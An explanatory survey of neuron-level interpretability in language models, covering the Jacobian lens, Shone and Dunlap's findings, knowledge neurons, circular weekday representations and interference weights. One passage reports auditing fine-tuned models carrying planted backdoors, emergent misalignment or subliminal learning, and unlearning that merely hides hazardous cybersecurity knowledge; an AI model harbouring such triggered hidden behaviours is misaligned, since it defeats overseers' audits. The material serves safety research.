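Shone and Dunlap study a neuron through its output vector. Because this vector is fixed, one can try to interpret it without looking at any text that makes the neuron fire. The simplest way is to multiply the vector by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. This works poorly if later layers transform what the neuron wrote.

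The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. It comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation as a series of nudges. Change the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$, record how the final layer moves, and average the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix, $J_\ell$. For a neuron in that layer, the lens gives

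$$\text{token scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. For the negative pole, every score changes sign.

Suppose a neuron's output vector in a two-dimensional stream is (1, 0). If later layers, on average, halve the first number and add its original value to the second, the vector reaches the end as (0.5, 1).

| Token | Its row in the unembedding | Score without the lens | Score with the lens |
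|---|---|---|---|
| "music" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| "boat" | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

Read directly, the neuron seems to promote "music". Once the later layers have done their work, it mostly promotes "boat".

The lens is an average, so it can misdescribe a neuron whose effect depends on context. In Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey also report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The lens also describes everything in terms of tokens, so it suits a neuron that promotes "boat" better than one that tracks how many brackets are open.

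### What Shone and Dunlap found

The "John" neuron, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows why the output side can be useful. Its automatic description, from Choi and colleagues' database, covers the texts on which the neuron fires, which have little in common, so the description doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it subtracts its output vector. Reading the vector with its sign reversed gives "John".

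Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Mixed outputs should be much more common if neurons combined unrelated features and passed them all on.

As the "John" neuron shows, this result is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on a mixture of unrelated texts. But it changes what one should conclude from that finding, because a neuron that fires on two topics may be making the same contribution in both. The "John" neuron would still be a poor way to monitor a model for discussion of password cracking, since it also fires on the Gospels.

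The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which Shone and Dunlap tested by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If every layer used its own code, a vector that meant "boat" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20, and one would have to interpret each layer separately. The architecture makes a shared code plausible, because a vector written in layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless something removes it, and later neurons can add to it most easily by using the same direction.

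Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. For example, if eight neurons each add 0.5 to the right answer's score, and that score is 3 higher than the next-highest, removing any five of them still leaves the right answer ahead by 0.5. Ablating the neurons one at a time would never change the answer, which would suggest that none of them matters.

The neurons that contributed to a fact generally represented concepts related to it, and the model reached the answer by several paths. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. Their evidence that facts are spread out comes from interventions. That they are readable is less surprising than it sounds, because many of the neurons active on a question about the Gospels will relate to Christianity whether or not they help with the answer. The finding is useful because changing the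 related neurons also affects the answer.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons in place of tools that researchers have to train. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, without any labelled examples.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, when labels are available, a probe trained on them is hard to beat with sparse autoencoder latents. Neurons have the advantage of already being part of the model, so using them requires neither labels nor a second network.

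Choosing neurons without labels also avoids selecting ones that match the labels only by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and so 917,504 poles. Suppose someone searched all of them for one that separated ten harmful passages from ten harmless ones, and each pole had an independent 50% chance of firing on each passage. The chance of any given pole getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so the search would find about one perfect detector by luck, on average.

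One can steer a model by adding a neuron's output vector directly to the residual stream. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. It is some of the best evidence that the vectors affect behaviour as their labels suggest, because steering doesn't depend on what usually makes the neuron fire.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models they tested had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Fine-tuning tended to reuse what neurons already did, so labels from the original model were still informative, and the neurons helped an auditor find these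 hidden behaviours.

The last case study examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The versions whose forgetting carried over to new questions appeared to work rather like a backdoor triggered by hazardous subject matter.

### Which texts the results rest on

The question that testingthewaters raised about Goodfire's choice of texts applies to the descriptions too, since a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual text that matters most for safety. The post proposes five kinds of text to try:

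- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as a sequence of observations from a randomly generated process with hidden states
- gibberish made of random words or phrases
- "glitch" tokens and sequences, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other texts that developers emphasise in later stages of training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts.

The objection identifies a gap in the evidence rather than a failure. A neuron's weights are the same on every text, so the formula for its activation still holds on gibberish, but its label might not. If a prompt sets up a game in which "Colorado" means "stop", the Colorado neuron may still fire as described while later layers use its output for something new. Goodfire's detection test would count that as a success.

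testingthewaters also suggests a useful baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. Knowing that a neuron for Colorado fired on a passage about Denver adds little. Shone and Dunlap's audits come closer to meeting this standard, because a prompt can't reveal a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the weights. Those behaviours were planted for the purpose, however, and natural ones may be harder to find.

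The focus on strong activations may also miss many of the activations a model needs. Tigges and colleagues found most of a neuron's influence in the top and bottom 3% of its activations, or 6% in total. By inneratom-ai's count, the same model needs about 12% of its active neurons on each token. If the percentiles cover all the tokens on which a neuron runs, at least half of the activations the model needs lie outside the ranges that the descriptions handle best.

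### Earlier findings and complex behaviour

Some of these findings predate 2026. Tigges and colleagues cite many earlier studies that treated neurons as meaningful units, and inneratom-ai credits researchers at the nonprofit Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful. Arora and colleagues reported that result in their paper on subject–verb agreement and state capitals. The new claims are mainly about how widespread readable neurons are, and the broadest, the 90% figure, is the least formally tested.

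*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects reactions to Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

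Hilton's figure is about explaining what a model does, and Cammarata's 90% is about labelling its parts, so the two don't directly conflict. Even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out how the neurons interact. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to account for most of one grammatical distinction. The neurons' inputs may also be harder to interpret than their outputs. Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the neurons get their inputs.

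Potts's criticism is harder to defend after the November papers, which replaced many of the essay's impressions with measurements. But those papers mostly examine one neuron at a time, or a few chosen for a known task. Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

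## Why one unit is seldom the whole of a concept

An accurate label for a neuron or a latent supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. If a unit fires on passages about Colorado, that does not show that it responds only to Colorado, that it stores the model's knowledge of Colorado, or that turning it up makes the model produce more text about Colorado. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence, and experiments have found cases where each one fails.

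### From top examples to a meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They call these units neurons, but they are coordinates of the final-layer vector for a marker at the start of each sentence.

Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to those about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates. In novels, those sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Across four collections of text, researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

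Two annotators also read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A pattern in a unit's top-activating sentences was therefore no evidence that the unit was special compared with a random direction.

This is probably because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. For any direction, the ten sentences in one collection that lie furthest along it tend to be close together, so they resemble each other.

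Pooling the collections would not necessarily reveal both patterns. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from pairs of collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection activated the unit more strongly than any from the other, so the pooled top ten would show only one pattern.

Later methods avoid the crudest form of this problem. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so there is more reason to expect them to differ from random directions. Tigges and colleagues also check whether a description predicts when a neuron fires, and a pattern found in only one collection of text would fail that check on text from another. But the check covers only the kinds of text it includes, which is the objection testingthewaters raised.

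Reading a neuron's output vector, as Shone and Dunlap do, is a better reply, although the J-lens reading still depends somewhat on the prompts used to calculate it.

### From a detector to a location

Even if a unit reliably detects a concept, other units may carry the same information, and the model may rely on those instead. Méloux and colleagues point out that brain researchers face a similar problem, known as reverse inference. A brain region usually takes part in several functions, so activity there doesn't reveal which function a person is using.

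Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguished the information a model encodes from the information it uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, and their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector. They used three methods to rank the coordinates for attributes such as tense and gender. Two methods used probes, and the third simply compared a coordinate's average value for, say, masculine words with its average for feminine ones.

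The ranking that gave the best probes from a few coordinates was worse than the simple comparison of averages at finding coordinates that the model used. Probe accuracy could also mislead because, for some attributes, one kind of probe did better with randomly chosen coordinates than another did with its top-ranked ones.

The researchers then tested how changing the coordinates affected the model's predictions. They could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. Zeroing the top 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 produced errors on only 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 towards the other gender produced errors on 49%, and in 37% of all cases the model predicted the right word in the wrong gender.

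Redundancy can explain why setting a few coordinates to zero leaves the model's choice unchanged, while pushing them to negative values reverses it. Suppose 20 coordinates each add 1 to the evidence for "masculine", and the model chooses masculine whenever the total is above zero. Setting five of them to zero leaves a total of 15, so the model still chooses masculine. Moving those five from 1 to −4 brings the total to −5, so the model chooses feminine.

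The shifts were very large, however. The top-ranked coordinate moved by eight times the difference between the two averages. If a coordinate averages 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones, a shift of that size takes a typical masculine word's value from 1 to −15. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to these coordinates, but it is weaker evidence that those layers depend on the coordinates at normal values.

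If a network spreads information over many units, combinations of units may also be easier to understand. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In the image classifier AlexNet, the most important components explained more of the network's function than the most important neurons did, and people found them easier to interpret. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that an old architecture can make neurons unusually hard to interpret.

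Neurons in modern language models may still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons that contribute to a fact can be spread out and still have labels related to it. But it is a mistake to treat one of these neurons as the whole concept. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, as one would expect if a concept extends beyond the neurons someone has picked.

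### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact, such as the capital of Canada, is stored in two to five MLP neurons. Their method scores each neuron by its estimated effect on the right answer and keeps those that score highly on a large enough share of differently worded prompts. It then adjusts this share until two to five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a product of the method.

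Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words like "several" and "both" that the search had not used, and made most singular words more likely.

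But this rarely changed the model's choice. On the test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. An earlier study found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The plural neuron also affected the word "scattered". English allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" appears more often before plural nouns. So the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together, rather than the grammatical rule its label suggests.

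Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits a fact by rewriting MLP weights. After an edit, GPT-2 XL produced advice to see a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

There is strong evidence that a fact is not stored in just a handful of neurons, but weaker evidence that the neurons' labels are wrong. The plural neuron did shift probabilities in roughly the expected direction, and redundancy could explain why the model's final choice stayed the same. Arora and colleagues found a larger effect from a single "say a capital" neuron, which could change the top answer on most of their questions, although it controlled a step in the calculation rather than storing the fact.

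### From strong firings to all firings

Researchers usually label a unit based on its strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that these activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's effect on the network. Weaker activations often came from very different inputs, which the strongest ones did not predict. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

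The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can account for little of its total effect, even if, as Tigges and colleagues found, neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 3% is 300 million tokens, and a reader of the top 20 passages sees almost none of them. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times at a strength of 10 and 10,000 times at a strength of 3, and its effect is proportional to its activation. The 20 strongest firings then provide 200 of 30,200 units, or 0.7% of the total effect.

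A neuron can matter even when its weighted sum is negative, though researchers who are used to ReLU often treat it as off. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, using three models with SwiGLU neurons, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the 1% of neurons whose gate sums had a distribution furthest from a bell curve, and set only their negative gate sums to zero.

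Within that range, a neuron's activation can differ between two tokens even when its gate sum is negative on both. If the input sum is 4 for both tokens, a gate sum of −1 gives an activation of −1.08, and a gate sum of −5 gives −0.13. The intervention sets both activations to zero, which removes the difference. In Pythia-1.4B, which has ungated GELU neurons, the researchers found a neuron that separates words such as "for" and "the" in much the same way.

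The intervention made all three models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama, the extra prediction errors fell mainly on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, not on nouns or main verbs. As a control, the researchers applied the same change to enough of the other neurons (20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model) to raise perplexity by the same amount. This left grammar largely intact, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any damage of this size would harm grammar.

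But 1% of Llama's neurons is about 4,600. The result shows that a group of neurons carries grammatical information at negative values. It doesn't show that any one of them has a grammatical meaning.

The best answer to concerns about weak activations comes from Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, who found that zeroing most of them raised loss only modestly. However, this result and the one behind those concerns come from different models, and Goodfire left the shared expert unchanged, which could handle much of the grammar. An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Goodfire's paper has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which a SwiGLU neuron produces when both of its sums are negative.

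### From one direction to one concept

A neuron or latent writes along one direction, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies only in strength. Days of the week fit less easily because they repeat in a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent days and months as circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes three days after Friday.

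If Monday is day 0, day $d$ sits at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\; \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

Adding three days rotates the point by three sevenths of a circle. Friday is day 4, so adding three gives day 7, which is Monday again. This addition requires both coordinates. Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so a unit that depended only on that coordinate would respond equally to both days and look polysemantic.

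An autoencoder could instead have one latent for each day. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) notes that separate directions can cover the points of such a shape but lose the grouping. A list of seven latents doesn't show that the days belong together or what order they come in. The same paper found that much of the structure in one layer of Qwen 3.5 is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes, so single directions may suit many concepts.

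*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) steered models along curves for concepts such as colour and temperature. The outputs changed smoothly, which suggests that the models use the intermediate positions along these curves.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the idea that models represent weekdays on a continuous ring. Its researchers took 32,799 pieces of web text that end in a weekday, replaced that day with each of the seven in turn, and recorded the model's activations. Comparing the days within the same text matters because context may move all seven points together. A Wednesday in an unusual text could then land where a ring would put a point halfway to Thursday, without meaning anything between the two. One latent per day is a fairly good description if the days are separate spokes, but not if the model uses a continuous ring.

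Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treats the circular representation of weekdays as a mild exception to the hypothesis, because a linear probe can still read it. His own experiments challenge the stronger assumptions that adding more of a direction gives more of the same concept and that adding two directions gives both concepts.

Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it is applied. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

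Nonlinear layers make this possible. Suppose later neurons combine to give the following response to a vector added at strength $\alpha$:

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha-2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha-3)$$

This is 1 when $\alpha$ is 2, and 0 when $\alpha$ is below 1 or above 3. Three more responses of this kind, centred on other strengths, would give one direction four separate effects. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ outputs 0 when only one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and fires when both are.

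Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they may be nothing like the directions a model normally uses. He answers this objection by saying that averages of activations and autoencoder latents are no more natural, and he asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. A neuron's output vector seems more natural than either, since the model itself adds it to the residual stream. But researchers who steer with it often use strengths that the neuron never reaches by itself.

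Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. He shows that others don't, but he doesn't establish how common the nonlinear ones are. A label checked by steering at one strength therefore needs to be checked again at other strengths and in combination with other vectors.

### From readable units to a readable computation

Even if every unit has a correct label, reading the model's computation from the connections between units can fail. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows why, using a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

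The researchers calculate virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. For a current token with vector $e_i$ and a possible next token with output weights $u_j$, the virtual weight is $u_j \cdot e_i$. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions, so it can't keep every unrelated pair at right angles. Some virtual weights are by-products of this shortage, and the researchers use the term "interference weights" for those that are irrelevant or harmful. Earlier work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, examined interference weights in a toy model much like the one that stores features in overlapping directions.

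The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model has to predict "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. A bad label can't explain this weight, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

The model still correctly predicts "E". The direct path from the current token scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score. If each path gave its top token 5 points, "E" 3 points and every other token none, "E" would total 9 points and the other three 5 each. Someone who read only the largest connection on each path would predict the wrong token from all three.

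To find the connections (virtual weights) that matter, the researchers measured how much each one changes the model's predictions and whether it lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest weights from "IN". Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01.

Every pair of units has its own virtual weight, so there are about 331 million of them. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would still take 2.43% of these weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

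Turner and colleagues think a better set of units would give a sparser description, and some of the units they used for the MLP layer were polysemantic. Large virtual weights are not always misleading. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, for example, the largest ones sensibly connected it to pieces of Chinese characters. But interference weights would remain a problem even if neurons were shown to be readable, because these weights arise in the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects something like superposition.

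### What counts as one concept

Cammarata raises the case of related idioms in two languages. For example, a neuron pole might fire on both the English "raining cats and dogs" and the French "il pleut des cordes" ("it's raining ropes"). The pole responds to one concept if the concept is heavy rain, and to two if each idiom counts as its own concept.

A few such decisions can greatly change a headline figure. Suppose that, of 100 poles, 60 respond to one idea in one language, 30 to one idea in two languages and 7 to two related ideas, while 3 remain unexplained. The 7 and the 3 are close to Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, but the split of the other 90 into 60 and 30 is invented.

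| What counts as one concept | Monosemantic poles |
|---|---|
| One idea in one language | 60% |
| One idea in any language | 90% |
| A group of related ideas | 97% |

The model is the same in every row. The figure changes again if we count neurons instead of poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two meanings, one for each pole.

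Counting functions instead of topics, as Tigges and colleagues do, removes only some of this ambiguity. If the rain neuron makes words about wet weather more likely in both languages, it has one function. If it helps to complete the idioms, later layers must produce "dogs" in English and "cordes" in French, and someone could reasonably count two functions.
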